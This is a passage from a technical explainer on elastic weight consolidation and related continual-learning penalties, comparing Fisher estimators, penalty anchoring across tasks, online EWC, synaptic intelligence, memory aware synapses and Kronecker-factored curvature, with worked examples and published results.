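Van de Ven trained networks on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 with the task identity given, using 30 random seeds per estimator and a wide range of λ values. The table shows each estimator's average final accuracy at its best λ, with standard errors, and the training time it added on Split CIFAR-10.

| Estimator | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Added time (s) |
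|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 |
| Exact on 500 samples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 |
| Empirical | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 |
| Batched | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 |
| No protection | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 0 |

On Split MNIST, the choice of estimator makes no real difference once λ is tuned. On Split CIFAR-10, there is only weak evidence for van de Ven's claim that the exact computation is substantially better. Its lead over the empirical Fisher is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs are independent, so the gap could easily arise by chance. Its lead over sampled labels is 1.1 points, with a similar standard error. But even the worst estimator beats plain fine-tuning by almost 14 points, about nine standard errors.

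The exact computation on 500 samples looks like the best default for these tasks. It takes as long as the batched method, avoids the bias that comes from using the true labels, and scored at least as well. Van de Ven likewise recommends reducing the number of samples before approximating the average over labels.

This advice is harder to follow when there are many classes, because the exact method, as van de Ven implements it, needs a separate gradient for each class. The tasks in these tests had only two classes. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, sampling a label is more practical.

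But estimates from drawn labels are noisy when the network is confident. With p = 0.999, almost the entire Fisher value comes from a label with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn. There is a 61% chance that this label never appears in 500 draws, in which case the estimate is about a thousand times too small. Some programs avoid the noise by always using the most likely label, but this gives 0.01 instead of 0.09 in the example with p = 0.9. For regression with squared error, this method always gives zero.

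### The dispute over true labels

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the "empirical Fisher", despite its name, is not an estimate of the Fisher information from data, because the true labels do not come from the model's distribution. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already warned that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the Fisher information as a measure of curvature.

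The problem is easy to miss because the terminology is inconsistent. Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the version with labels drawn from the model, since its inputs come from data. Chaudhry and colleagues call the version with true labels simply "the Fisher", and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still defines the Fisher matrix with true labels.

Kunstner and colleagues make their case most simply with squared error. If f(x) is the network's prediction and r its error on an example, then

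Fisher = Σ ∇f∇fᵀ

Empirical Fisher = Σ r²∇f∇fᵀ

As the fit improves and the residual r approaches zero, the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian, but the empirical Fisher approaches zero. Huszár assumes near-perfect predictions on task A to justify replacing the Hessian in EWC. He calls the replacement the empirical Fisher, but the assumption supports using the Fisher matrix instead.

The factor r² also gives the most influence to the examples the network fits worst. This changes the relative sizes of the Fisher values, and adjusting λ can't correct that. Suppose one weight affects only examples predicted correctly with probability 0.9, and another affects only examples predicted correctly with probability 0.99. In the logistic model, the exact Fisher protects the first weight 9 times as strongly as the second, and the empirical Fisher protects it 100 times as strongly.

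Chaudhry and colleagues defend the empirical Fisher by arguing that the exact Fisher takes too much computation, since it needs several gradients per example. They also argue that the two behave similarly in a well-trained network, because it puts nearly all its probability on the true label.

Computing time is not a reason to prefer true labels to sampled ones, since both need only one gradient per example, and van de Ven's tests found that they took the same time. The true and empirical Fisher both approach zero as the model becomes confident in the correct labels, but their ratio does not approach 1. In the logistic model, when the prediction is correct and has probability p, the true Fisher is p/(1 − p) times the empirical Fisher. This ratio is 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99.

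According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher converges to the Fisher only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data for the model's capacity. High accuracy does not guarantee that the two are close. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong on data that violated the model's assumptions, even though the model was at least 85% accurate on that data, compared with 73% on data that satisfied the assumptions.

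Their experiments concern optimisation, where an algorithm divides the gradient by the curvature matrix, and a value close to zero can produce a huge step. In EWC, a value that is too small only leaves a weight underprotected. This may be one reason the empirical Fisher did little harm in van de Ven's tests. There is still little reason to prefer the true labels, since drawing labels from the model takes no more computation.

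### Confident networks

Even the exact Fisher shrinks towards zero as a classifier becomes confident. In the logistic model it equals p(1 − p), and in a softmax classifier the matrix S shrinks in the same way. The table shows this effect when the true label is class 1. It also compares the rise in loss that the exact penalty predicts with the true rise, both for a weight change that lowers p to 0.5.

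| p at the source solution | Exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Predicted rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 0.024 | 0.69 |

At p = 0.999, the penalty underestimates the damage by a factor of 29, even though the Fisher value equals the second derivative. As in the earlier example with L_A = ⅔w³, the error comes from the quadratic approximation, so a more accurate estimate of the Fisher cannot fix it. Computing the Fisher with true labels makes the error worse because its value then shrinks much faster.

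Chaudhry and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Fisher values near zero at a minimum of the loss leave the network almost unprotected. They partly remedied this by keeping a running average of the values during training instead of computing them only at the end.

Liu and Chang present the problem as a new finding in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) and propose a different correction. After training on a task, they multiply all the class scores by −1, compute the loss with the true labels, and square its gradients. This turns a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one, so its gradient is large. In the logistic example, the value becomes p², which is 0.81 at p = 0.9 and 0.998 at p = 0.999.

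This raised final accuracy from 10.6% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100 divided into ten equal tasks, where the model had to infer the task and no examples were stored. Liu and Chang also trained a model that takes both images and text on four tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the first task, answering questions about images, ended at 33.6% instead of 18.7%, while accuracy on the last task was 59% in both cases.

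The new values no longer estimate curvature, because they rise with confidence while the Hessian falls. The Taylor expansion used to derive the penalty therefore does not justify them. Liu and Chang argue that the reversal concentrates protection on the weights of the correct class, but this depends on the number of classes. With only two classes, the wrong one receives nearly all the reversed probability, and the weights of both get equal protection.

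It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reversal and how much from a stronger penalty. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, whose version of EWC squares batch gradients. For images of one CIFAR-100 class, the importance values for that class's output weights totaled 0.219 with ordinary EWC and 41.38 with the reversal, so the same λ would give a penalty almost 190 times stronger. For four other classes, the ratio ranged from about 18 to about 1,800, so the reversal does more than rescale the penalty. But Liu and Chang report a sweep of λ only for their own method and do not compare it with EWC using exact Fisher values and a tuned λ.

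## Three or more tasks: where to anchor the penalty

With a third task, the penalty has two possible anchors: θ*_A, where training on task A ended, and θ*_B, where training on task B ended with a penalty protecting A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use both, adding one penalty per past task, centred on the parameter values at the end of that task and weighted by its Fisher information. Huszár argues for a single penalty centred on the latest solution and weighted by the sum of the Fisher values from all past tasks.

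Both versions are in use. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues gave each past task its own penalty and anchor, all with the same λ. Van de Ven's 2025 study used the single penalty instead.

### The recursive derivation

The single penalty comes from applying the Laplace approximation again after each task. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after three tasks satisfies

log p(θ|D_A, D_B, D_C) = log p(D_C|θ) + log p(θ|D_A, D_B) + constant

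The posterior after A and B now serves as the prior for C. Computing it exactly would require the data from task A, but the two-task derivation already supplies an approximation:

−log p(θ|D_A, D_B) ≈ L_B(θ) + ½ Σ λ_A F_A,i(θ_i − θ*_A,i)² + constant

The right-hand side is the loss that the network minimised during training on task B, so its gradient at θ*_B is zero and an expansion there needs only the curvature. The penalty for A has the same curvature, λ_A F_A,i, everywhere. The curvature of L_B is approximately λ_B F_B,i, where λ_B is the penalty strength for task B. The loss for task C is then

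L_C(θ) + ½ Σ (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(θ_i − θ*_B,i)²

The same step works after every later task. The anchor moves to the newest solution, and the newest Fisher values are added to a running sum. If there is a Gaussian prior, its constant enters the sum only once. The computer can discard earlier anchors and separate Fisher values, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Ritter and colleagues used the same recursion with a fuller estimate of the curvature.

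### Counting the first task twice

A network with one parameter shows how the two versions differ. Let the three losses be

L_A = ½θ², L_B = ½(θ − 1)², L_C = ½(θ − 2)²

The sum of the losses for tasks A, B and C is lowest at θ = 1. Training on A ends at θ = 0. Training on B with the penalty ½θ² and λ = 1 then ends at θ = 0.5, the multitask minimum for A and B. The result of training on C depends on where the penalty is anchored.

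| Penalty during task C | Anchor | Curvature | Final θ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per past task | 0 and 0.5 | 1 each | 0.833 | 1.042 |
| The same two, merged | 0.25 | 2 | 0.833 | 1.042 |
| Single, at the latest solution | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| None (multitask training) | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the sum of two quadratic penalties is also a quadratic penalty, so their version can also run in constant memory. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where to anchor the penalty, rather than how many penalties to use.

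Separate penalties give task A too much weight because the second penalty is centred on 0.5, a compromise between the two tasks, rather than on the point where training on B alone would have ended. At 0.5, L_B still has a slope of −0.5, which the penalty for A balances. A penalty centred there equals half of L_A plus half of L_B, up to a constant. Adding the original penalty for A raises the weight of A to 1.5 and leaves B with 0.5.

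The imbalance gets worse with more tasks. If all tasks have the same curvature and every λ is 1, the final θ is a weighted average of the tasks' own best values. Multitask training on K tasks gives each one a weight of 1/K. Separate penalties give the newest task a weight of 1/K and every earlier task k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). The first task therefore keeps half the total weight no matter how many tasks follow, while the ninth of ten tasks gets 1/90. If the best values are independent random draws from one distribution, the expected total loss exceeds the multitask minimum by 8% for three tasks and 22% for ten.

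### The published reply, and what tuning can hide

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 with *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*, published in the same journal as the EWC paper. They agreed that the two penalties differ when there are more than two tasks, but argued that theirs works in practice.

That shows separate penalties can work, but Huszár's objection is that they don't follow from the Bayesian argument used to justify them. Penalties that double-count can still give good accuracy. In the three-task example, the total loss is only 4% above the minimum.

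Experiments with a tuned λ are also a poor way to detect the bias. Suppose the example uses the same λ for both penalties, from task B onward. At λ ≈ 0.71, training on B ends at 0.586 and training on C ends at exactly 1, the multitask minimum. Task B still has only 0.41 times the weight of each of the other two tasks, but this doesn't show in the result because B's own minimum is also at 1.

Using a separate λ for each task can hide more of the bias. Huszár notes that giving later tasks a larger λ partly offsets it, so an automatic search over the λ values may remove any sign of it. In the example, setting λ_A = 0 and λ_B = 2 during task C makes the separate penalties identical to the single one. In a real network, this works only if the Fisher values of A and B are proportional. Otherwise, setting λ_A to zero also discards the information about which parameters matter for A.

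### Corrected anchors for returning to old data

Someone who regains access to an old data set needs to remove its previous contribution to the penalty before training on it again. This isn't possible with the single penalty, because the running sum doesn't record each task's share. In the example, the penalty after task C has curvature 3 and is centred on 1. If the data for A become available again, adding L_A moves θ to 0.75, because A is now counted twice.

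Huszár therefore also derives a version with separate penalties and corrected anchors. The anchor for the newest task T is

θ̃_T,i = [(Σ_{t≤T} λ_t F_t,i) θ*_T,i − Σ_{t<T} λ_t F_t,i θ̃_t,i] / (λ_T F_T,i)

This formula omits the prior and restores a factor λ_T that is missing from the denominator in Huszár's note. For task B it gives (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 1, which is where training on B alone would have ended, and for task C it gives 2. The corrected penalties add up to the single penalty, apart from a constant. Revisiting A means dropping its penalty and training on L_A with the other two in place, which correctly leaves θ at 1. The uncorrected anchors, 0.5 for B and 0.833 for C, would move θ to 0.444.

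Revisiting a task's data allows its old Taylor expansion to be replaced with one made near the network's current parameters, as in Laplace propagation. This applies only if the old expansion used the same data. New examples of an old task are new evidence, so the old penalty should stay.

The corrected anchors take up memory for every task, and dividing by the Fisher value F_T,i can put an anchor very far away when that value is close to zero. But they let each penalty serve as a rough estimate of how much performance on its task has declined since the network learned it.

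### Online EWC

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned the single penalty into a method they call online EWC. Their system has two networks. One learns each new task with no penalty, and the other, the knowledge base, then learns to reproduce the first network's outputs. Online EWC protects older tasks in the knowledge base during this second phase. It can also work in an ordinary single network. The loss for task k is

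L_k(θ) + (λγ/2) Σ F*_{k−1,i}(θ_i − θ*_{k−1,i})²

After training on task k, the running total becomes F*_k = γF*_{k−1} + F_k. The decay factor γ is below 1, so each new task reduces the influence of all older ones. At γ = 0.95, a task's Fisher values lose half their weight after about 13 or 14 tasks. While the network learns the last of 50 tasks, the first task's values have 8% of their original weight.

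The decay is meant for tasks that come back. Online EWC removes a small share of every earlier task's contribution, because removing only the returning task's would require a separate record of it. The method therefore requires detecting when the task changes, but not identifying which task it is. Schwarz and colleagues also value the gradual forgetting itself, because a network of fixed size must eventually give up old tasks to make room for new ones.

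They also rescale each task's Fisher values to a common size, so that no task gets more protection merely because its values are large. They reason that small weight changes affect near-deterministic policies more, which makes the Fisher values for those policies larger. In the logistic model, the Fisher value instead shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain, but rescaling corrects the difference in overall size either way.

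Their largest test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with one alphabet per task. The networks went through the whole sequence up to five times. The table shows each method's average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five task orders, and its parameter count as reported in the paper.

| | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
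| Plain fine-tuning | 26.2 ± 4.6 | 60.7 ± 3.8 | 217,000 |
| EWC, one penalty per task | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 11,100,000 |
| Online EWC | 70.0 ± 3.2 | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 446,000 |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3 ± 3.3 | 82.8 ± 1.4 | 659,000 |
| A separate network per task | 88.3 | – | 5,680,000 |

Online EWC did at least as well as separate penalties with about a twenty-fifth of the memory. But this is weak evidence for the new anchor, because the three-point lead is about the size of the variation between task orders, and online EWC had a decay factor to tune as well as λ. Schwarz and colleagues chose both by validation accuracy on all 50 alphabets, which requires data from earlier tasks. When they tracked accuracy on the first alphabet while training on the other 49, they saw no significant difference between online EWC and separate penalties.

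*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* gives another derivation of online EWC. It starts from variational continual learning, which fits an approximate distribution to the whole posterior instead of matching the curvature at its peak. It then changes how heavily this fit weights the data and obtains online EWC as a limiting case.

### What the latest solution may have lost

The single penalty relies on θ*_B as a summary of tasks A and B. If training on B moved the parameters too far from θ*_A, the new anchor preserves that error. If θ had ended at 0.9 in the example instead of 0.5, the single penalty would lead to 1.27 after task C, while separate penalties would lead to 0.97, much closer to the multitask minimum of 1. The old anchor at 0 counts task A too heavily, but it also pulls the parameters back after such an error.

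Schwarz and colleagues found a case where this kind of protection may have helped. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 30 units, on five permutations of MNIST without tuning the settings. With only 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate penalties gave higher accuracy than online EWC on every task. With 10,000 steps, separate penalties made the most recent tasks harder to retain. Online EWC retained the older tasks poorly, although it still beat plain training. Schwarz and colleagues expect online EWC to do better when training converges, and the recursive derivation also assumes convergence.

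Even with perfect convergence, Fisher values from earlier tasks become outdated. F_A describes the curvature of L_A at θ*_A, but the single penalty applies it around θ*_B and then around every later solution. This approximation is exact only if L_A is quadratic. In the earlier example with L_A = ⅔w³, the curvature is 0 at w = 0, where task A ended, and 4 at w = 1, where task B ended. The running sum would still use 0 for task A, leaving it unprotected during task C.

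Schwarz and colleagues say that the Fisher values should ideally be recomputed at each new solution, but reject this because it takes too much computation. It is also impossible without the old data. Each new task therefore adds another approximation to a total that already contains earlier errors. Separate penalties avoid moving the old curvature to a new anchor, but they also rely on an expansion around a point the network may have left long ago.

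### A network that becomes too stiff

Fisher values are never negative, so without decay their sum can only grow. In the one-parameter example, the single penalty lets task k move θ only 1/k of the way from the anchor to the task's own best value. Multitask training would also give the new task a weight of 1/k, so this isn't a flaw in itself.

The stiffness does harm when the penalty restricts changes that the old tasks could tolerate. If task A depends only on x + y, the network can raise x and lower y by the same amount without affecting the task, but a diagonal penalty resists both changes. After many tasks, nearly every parameter may have a large total F_i, even if some combination of changes would suit all the tasks. The growing sum also makes training less stable. The limit that Lubana and colleagues recommend for ηλF_i applies to the summed F_i, so if ten tasks depend equally on one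 parameter, the largest safe λ is a tenth of what it would be for one task.

Decay limits how large the total can grow, but it also weakens the protection of old tasks. If every task adds the same Fisher value F, the undecayed sum is 49F during the fiftieth task. With γ = 0.95, the sum is 17.5F at that point and can never exceed 19F.

Too large a λ can also restrict changes to the network's weights too much. When Liu and Chang varied λ for their modified EWC on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy peaked at a λ of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 and fell at higher values.

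Schwarz and colleagues measured the loss of plasticity on Atari games. They trained an agent on one to five games and then on a new game, and compared its score on the new game with that of an agent trained only on that game. The table gives the results as percentages of the single-game agent's score.

| Games learned before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 117 | 125 | 117 | 105 | 98 |
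| EWC, one penalty per task | 55 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 54 |
| Online EWC | 53 | 53 | 49 | 50 | 57 |

They attribute the low scores under EWC to accumulated penalties. But the damage was almost complete after one game and did not grow over the next four, so in this test the penalty from a single game was already too restrictive. Neither the choice of anchor nor the decay factor made much difference. On eight 3D mazes, which were more alike than the Atari games, earlier training helped online EWC learn a new maze, but it helped plain fine-tuning more.

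## Other estimates of which weights matter

The Fisher values in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measure how much each parameter matters when it changes alone, so EWC can't distinguish a combined change that ruins the source task from an equally large one that hardly affects it. Researchers have proposed penalties that either calculate each parameter's importance differently or also estimate how parameters interact.

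### What a diagonal misses

Suppose a unit in a network has two inputs that almost always take the same value, as neighbouring pixels often do. Its output then depends mainly on the sum of the two weights, x + y. Rotating the source loss from the earlier two-parameter example by 45° gives a case of this kind:

H = [[5.05, 4.95], [4.95, 5.05]]

L_A = ½(5.05x² + 9.9xy + 5.05y²)

A linear unit with squared error has a Hessian of this shape if its two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98. The curvatures are still 10 and 0.1, but the steep direction is now x = y and the flat one is x = −y. Both diagonal entries are 5.05, so a penalty that uses only the diagonal is uniform across the two parameters.

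The table shows where training ends when the new task's minimum lies in the flat direction, at (1, −1), or in the steep direction, at (1, 1). The new task's loss is half the squared distance from that minimum, and λ is 1.

| New minimum | Penalty | Source loss | New loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | None | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| (1, −1) | Diagonal | 0.003 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| (1, −1) | Full Hessian | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.091 |
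| (1, 1) | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (1, 1) | Diagonal | 0.273 | 0.697 | 0.970 |
| (1, 1) | Full Hessian | 0.083 | 0.826 | 0.909 |

In the flat direction, the diagonal penalty blocks a nearly harmless move, and the total loss is seven times that of plain fine-tuning. In the steep direction, the same penalty is too weak and lets the source loss rise to 0.27 instead of 0.083. Tuning λ can fix either case, but the first needs λ ≈ 0.02 and the second λ ≈ 2, so no single value works well for a network that has to move in both directions.

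The error can be much larger in a real layer. *Layers Matter* (2026) proves that the largest curvature of a layer with d weights can be anywhere from 1 to d times the average of the diagonal entries. The ratio reaches d when the loss curves in only one direction. The example is close to that extreme, with a ratio of 1.98 out of a possible 2, and trained networks also tend to have few steep directions.

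*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured how closely two simple matrices resemble the full Fisher matrix, on a scale where 1 means proportional to it. The diagonal scored about 0.09 and a uniform penalty about 0.01. Since the diagonal is part of the full matrix, its score means that the diagonal entries contribute less than 1% of the full matrix's sum of squared entries. EWC, which uses only the diagonal, still forgot less than plain training in this experiment, but the full Fisher matrix reduced forgetting further.

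### Synaptic intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed measuring a parameter's importance during training instead of afterwards. At each step, their method multiplies the parameter's gradient by its change and adds the result to a running total:

ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t)[θ_i(t + 1) − θ_i(t)]

For small steps, the product g_i(t)[θ_i(t + 1) − θ_i(t)] is the change in loss caused by moving parameter i, so ω_i is that parameter's share of the total drop in loss. When the task ends, the method divides this credit by the squared distance the parameter has moved:

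Ω_i = ω_i / [(θ_i,end − θ_i,start)² + ξ]

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Training on the new task then uses the penalty c Σ Ω_i(θ_i − θ*_A,i)², where c sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does. With several past tasks, Ω_i is the sum of the values from each task.

The division turns credit into an estimate of curvature. In the unrotated example, where L_A = 5x² + 0.05y², training from (1, 1) to (0, 0) gives x a credit of 5 and y a credit of 0.05. Both parameters move a distance of 1, so with ξ near zero and c = 1 the penalty is 5x² + 0.05y², which equals L_A. Zenke and colleagues chose the formula so that each parameter's penalty is the parabola that has its minimum at the end point and reproduces the drop in loss over the distance moved. If the loss is not quadratic, this parabola reflects the average shape of the loss along the path, not just the curvature at the end.

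Synaptic intelligence needs no extra pass through the source data, and it adds little computation because training already produces the gradients and updates it uses. But it has to run while the network learns the source task, so it can't be applied to a finished model unless those gradients and updates were recorded during training.

The result also depends on where training started. In the rotated example, gradient descent from (1, 0) moves y below zero and then back to zero, so y accumulates a credit of 1.21 with no net movement. Ω_y is about 12 with ξ = 0.1 and about 1,200 with ξ = 0.001, whereas half the true diagonal curvature is 2.5. Zenke and colleagues used both of these ξ values, for different tests. They show that the credits match the Hessian on average over random starting points, but each training run uses only one starting point.

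The opposite error can occur in a pretrained network. If a weight already has a good value for the source task, it barely moves, so its estimated importance is low even if the task depends on it heavily.

On ten permuted MNIST tasks, synaptic intelligence was only slightly less accurate than multitask training and about matched the published results for EWC. Zenke and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes. The network was more accurate with the penalty than with plain fine-tuning on every task except the last.

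### Memory aware synapses

Both EWC and synaptic intelligence estimate how the loss responds to each parameter. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, instead measure how strongly the network's output responds. If f(x; θ) is the list of outputs for input x, the importance of a parameter is

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_x |∂‖f(x; θ)‖² / ∂θ_i|

The penalty has the same form as before. Because the squared length of the output is a single number, each example needs only one backward pass instead of one per output. In two test sequences, forgetting averaged 0.50% with this shortcut and 0.51% without it.

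The formula doesn't use labels, so it can be applied to any inputs that resemble those the network will see, including unlabelled ones collected after training. The inputs can also be chosen to protect part of a task selectively. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight image recognition tasks, starting with flowers, and calculated the importance values from a single flower species. Accuracy fell by 2% on that species and by 8% on the flower task as a whole. The weaker protection left more room for new learning, and accuracy on the last task was 84% instead of 69%.

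Aljundi and colleagues also argue that their measure avoids gradients near zero, because training minimises the loss but not the output. Their argument holds for the class scores before the softmax but not for the probabilities after it. In the earlier logistic model, the measure based on probabilities is 2(2p − 1)p(1 − p), which falls from 0.144 at p = 0.9 to 0.002 at p = 0.999. The measure based on scores has a different flaw, because adding the same constant to every score changes the importance values but not the predictions.

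The penalties gave similar results on four two-task sequences built from photographs of flowers, birds and indoor scenes. The table shows averages over the four sequences, in percentage points.

| | Loss of accuracy on the first task | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| EWC | 1.2 | 53.4 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.7 | 53.6 |
| Memory aware synapses | 0.8 | 53.1 |

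The method that forgot least also learned the least, and a slightly larger λ would have the same effect with any of the three. On the longer sequence of eight tasks, memory aware synapses had a clearer lead, with average forgetting of 0.49% and an average accuracy two points above that of synaptic intelligence. Aljundi and colleagues chose the largest λ that still allowed acceptable accuracy on the new task, which requires no data from the old tasks.

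### Why the diagonal methods perform alike

In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) argues that synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. For synaptic intelligence, this is an unintended result of how programs estimate the gradient.

Each training step uses a batch gradient g + σ, where g is the true gradient and σ is noise that averages to zero. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameter by −η(g + σ). Synaptic intelligence multiplies this step by the same noisy gradient, which gives a credit of η(g + σ)². This credit averages η(g² + E[σ²]) rather than the correct ηg². Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflates the credits and compensated with a smaller c. Benzing found that the inflation was five to six times as large as the true credit.

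To separate the two parts, Benzing estimated the gradient from a second, independent batch, which removes the bias. A third version kept only the bias by multiplying each update by the difference between the two batch gradients. This difference is pure noise, so the third version should not work if the original explanation were right. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on ten permuted MNIST tasks and on the CIFAR sequence of Zenke and colleagues, with the penalty strength tuned separately for each method.

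| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Without the bias | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Memory aware synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the Fisher values | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher values (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

The noise is useful because its average square is close to the empirical Fisher information, apart from a factor for batch size. The square root comes from the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. The credit is therefore a sum of terms (g + σ)²/√v, which is roughly v/√v = √v. On permuted MNIST, synaptic intelligence's importance values had a correlation of almost 1 with √v. The correlation was weaker on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also influenced the updates.

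Benzing tested this explanation by predicting that larger batches, which have less noise, would harm synaptic intelligence more than a method that estimates √v directly. When the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048, the accuracy of synaptic intelligence fell from 97.2% to 96.2% on MNIST and from 74.4% to 70.0% on CIFAR. A method that used √v, with a correction for batch size, stayed at about 97% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR.

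In a confident classifier, the importance value from memory aware synapses is roughly proportional to the average size of the gradient, E|g|, while the Fisher value is the average square, E[g²]. If the gradients of two weights have distributions of the same shape but one is three times as wide, its E|g| is three times as large and its E[g²] nine times. The importance value is then roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher value. The correlation between these two quantities was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR. The relation depends on the mix of examples, so it is not a mathematical identity. With a single input in the logistic model, for example, memory aware synapses gives nearly twice the Fisher value itself.

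Taking the square root of the Fisher values does not follow from any Taylor expansion, but it narrows the range of the penalty, since a weight with 100 times another's Fisher value gets only 10 times the protection. This should reduce the instability that a few very large Fisher values can cause, and it also gives more protection to weights whose values are too small. But the square root did no better than the Fisher values themselves on MNIST and only 0.4 points better on CIFAR, a difference of about one and a half standard errors.

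The choice among these measures therefore matters little when c is well tuned, but using one of them still helps. On permuted MNIST, Benzing's best uniform penalty reached only 88% accuracy, and a penalty based on the size of the weights stayed below 95%.

### Kronecker factors

Ritter and colleagues keep the interactions between weights in the same layer. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, a its input, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to Wa, the layer's output before the activation function. The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is g_j a_i. The Fisher entry for two weights of the layer is therefore an average of products of four numbers:

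E[a_i a_k g_j g_l] ≈ E[a_i a_k] E[g_j g_l]

The approximation treats the inputs and the gradients as independent. The whole block of the Fisher matrix for that layer then follows from two small matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] for the inputs and G = E[ggᵀ] for the gradients. Their combination, A ⊗ G, is a Kronecker product: every entry of A multiplied by the whole of G. If ΔW is the change in the layer's weights since source training, the penalty for that layer is

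(λ/2) trace(ΔWᵀ G ΔW A)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the rotated example, A contains the correlation of 0.98 between the two inputs, so this penalty can leave the flat direction free.

A layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs has 160,000 weights. Its full Fisher block would have 25.6 billion entries, while A and G together have 320,000, twice as many as the diagonal. Martens and Grosse developed the approximation in 2015 for natural gradient descent, an optimisation method that has to invert the Fisher matrix. The time to invert the exact matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters (*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, 2026).

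A continual learning penalty needs no inverse, but every training step has to multiply ΔW by both factors. This takes the same time whatever the batch size, so it slows training most when batches are small. The approximation also ignores interactions between layers. The sum of two Kronecker products is usually not a Kronecker product, so with several tasks a program must either store a pair of factors for each task or approximate the sum.

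Ritter and colleagues tested the penalty on 50 permuted MNIST tasks, using a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Average accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, almost as high as with multitask training. For the diagonal version, they could not find a λ that let the network both remember the first task and learn the latest one well. The Kronecker version was more accurate on both tasks at every λ they showed.

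They also tried recomputing the curvature of all past tasks at each new solution, which requires the old data, but this did not significantly improve accuracy on permuted MNIST. Outdated curvature values, a theoretical weakness of the single penalty, therefore did much less harm in this test than leaving out the interactions.

The advantage was smaller when the network learned five different image collections in this order: MNIST digits, letters in computer fonts, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Each collection had ten classes and its own output head. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

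| | MNIST (first) | CIFAR-10 (last) | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 87.3 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| Single penalty, diagonal | 96.5 | 53.8 | 82.7 |
| Single penalty, Kronecker | 97.2 | 59.1 | 85.4 |

The Kronecker penalty protected the first task slightly better than the diagonal penalty did and still allowed more learning on the last task. Synaptic intelligence led to much more forgetting of MNIST than the other two methods, even though it performs like EWC in Benzing's tests. Benzing's analysis suggests that this happened because MNIST, the first task, was also the easiest. Synaptic intelligence's credits depend on how many steps training takes and how quickly the gradients shrink, so an easy task gets importance values that are too small.

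In a 2021 experiment by McInerney and colleagues, cited in *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026), EWC with Kronecker factors reduced forgetting by 51%, compared with 27% for the diagonal version. The experiment used BERT, an early language model, to link medical terms to database entries. New methods still often keep the diagonal to save computation, as *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) does.

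### A single direction for diffusion models

If the loss is steep in only one direction, storing that direction is enough. In the rotated example, a penalty on x + y alone gives a total loss of 0.100 when the new minimum is at (1, −1) and 0.909 when it is at (1, 1), almost the same as the losses with the full Hessian. Storing the direction takes two numbers, as many as storing the Hessian's diagonal.

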